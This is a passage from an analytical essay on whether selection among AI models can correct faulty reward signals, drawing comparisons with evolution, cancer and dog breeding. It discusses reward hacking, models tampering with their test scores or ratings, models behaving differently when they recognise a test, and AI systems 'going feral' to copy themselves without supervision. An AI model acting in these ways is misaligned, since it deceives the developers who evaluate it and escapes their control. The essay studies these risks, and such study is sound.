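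Inherited rewards might create a new form of reward hacking, in which the population raises the reward for whatever it already does. In stable conditions, Bailey found no such steady rise. But when genes could change and coins increased slowly, one way the survivors adapted was by becoming small and short-lived. The maximum lifespan fell from 200 seconds to 118, the population grew very large, and together the creatures collected nearly all the coins. Because the population was thriving, selection did not prevent this outcome, though it would have been the wrong one for a designer who wanted the creatures to stop collecting coins.

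No creature could alter its own reward during its life, and the penalty for pain, which included dying early, stayed fixed. The experiment therefore shows that selection can correct a faulty reward, but it does not test whether selection can stop an agent from tampering with its reward.

### What selection needs, and what AI development supplies

Selection requires a population whose members vary and pass on their traits. Gwern points out that firms vary and fail, yet do not improve as species do, because a successful firm cannot copy itself faithfully. AI systems have an advantage here because software can be copied perfectly. But they vary less, since a developer may run millions of copies of a single model, all with the same flaws. Chance also has more influence in small populations. As a rough rule, it outweighs selection when a difference in reproductive success is smaller than 1 divided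 by the population size. Among 30 agents, chance would outweigh any disadvantage below about 3%.

Exploiting a reward must also lead to real losses. But in AI training, a successful exploit usually earns more reward, so training makes it more common. The developer may later withdraw the model, but only if someone notices the problem and the developer considers it serious enough. Cancer involves a similar conflict between levels of selection. Selection within a body favours cells that divide without restraint, while selection among bodies favours those that keep such cells under control. For AI, the developer's choice between models would have to outweigh the tendency of training to reinforce exploits within each model.

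Natural selection also takes many generations. If a developer released four major versions a year, 44 generations would take 11 years. Developers do not have to wait that long, because they can diagnose a fault and correct it in the next version. Natural selection cannot do this, but it can remove a fault that nobody has noticed or understood.

Natural selection can check a reward signal only if the environment stays stable long enough for past losses to predict future ones. Each new AI model may have different tools and longer tasks than its predecessor. A more capable model can also find exploits that earlier models could not, much as people found ways to purify the drugs in plants, and tests on the earlier models give no direct protection against those exploits.

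No individual should be able to falsify the measure of success. An animal can deceive its senses, its mate or its own brain, but it cannot leave more descendants by falsely believing that it has them. Developers choose between models using test scores, user ratings and sales, all of which a model can influence without doing better work. Selection on these measures would spread models that cheat, whereas natural selection removes cheats. Suppose 1% of systems tamper with their scores and are therefore copied 10% more often than the others. The ratio of tamperers to honest systems then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and tamperers make up half of the population after about 48 generations.

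Models often identify situations as possible tests, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model that behaves differently in those situations can pass a test without being safe to use. Developers could rely more on results outside the model's control, such as the weight of the cans in a robot's bin, but many tasks produce no such result, or produce one only years later.

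### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

People often cite evolution as a warning about AI, because selection favoured fitness but produced animals that want food and sex. Byrnes distinguishes two versions of this comparison. In one, AI training corresponds to evolution, and the trained model corresponds to an animal with its own goals. In the other, which Byrnes prefers, AI training corresponds to one animal's learning during its lifetime, and the reward function that programmers write corresponds to the reward circuits the animal was born with. In this second version, nothing within training corrects the reward function the way natural selection corrected reward circuits, so programmers have to revise it themselves when it leads to bad results.

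Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, made related objections in 2023. Evolution shapes the brain's rewards and methods of learning, but each individual then learns afresh, and most of what it has learned disappears when it dies. AI training directly adjusts the network that people will go on to use, and does so far more often. Pope also disputes the usual interpretation of modern diets, arguing that people who love ice cream learned to want it by tasting it and finding it rewarding, rather than by carrying over tastes learned on the savannah.

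If Pope is right, modern diets are poor evidence that an AI system will abandon what it learned in training once training ends. But they are still good evidence of what happens when a learner with an old reward function encounters a new temptation while it is still learning, which is the case that matters most for reward tampering.

Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that evolution largely succeeded in making human brains serve genetic fitness, even though brains learn from substitutes for fitness and have invented agriculture, medicine and contraception. Measured by copies of genes, humans have done extremely well, with over 8 billion people compared with no more than a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees.

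This is a fair reply to anyone who treats contraception as proof of total failure, but the count mostly reflects the past. Birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to maintain their populations, and South Korean women have fewer than one child on average. Cannell also chose the most successful of several human species; others, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. And a population can flourish while some of its members ruin themselves with drugs, so such an average offers little reassurance to someone who depends on one powerful AI system.

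Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI developers would act as natural selection and favour selfish systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the process is closer to domestication, because people with foresight decide which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones.

In domestication, a breeder can reject an aggressive dog before it harms anyone, whereas natural selection acts only after a trait has reduced survival or reproduction. But breeders select only for traits they want and can see. Bulldog breeders wanted flat faces, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer who selects AI systems for high scores could end up copying one that has learned to falsify its scores.

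Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Natural selection would then act directly on these systems, and those that wasted resources on false rewards would tend to die out. The survivors would be those best at copying themselves, whether or not they still did anything their designers wanted.
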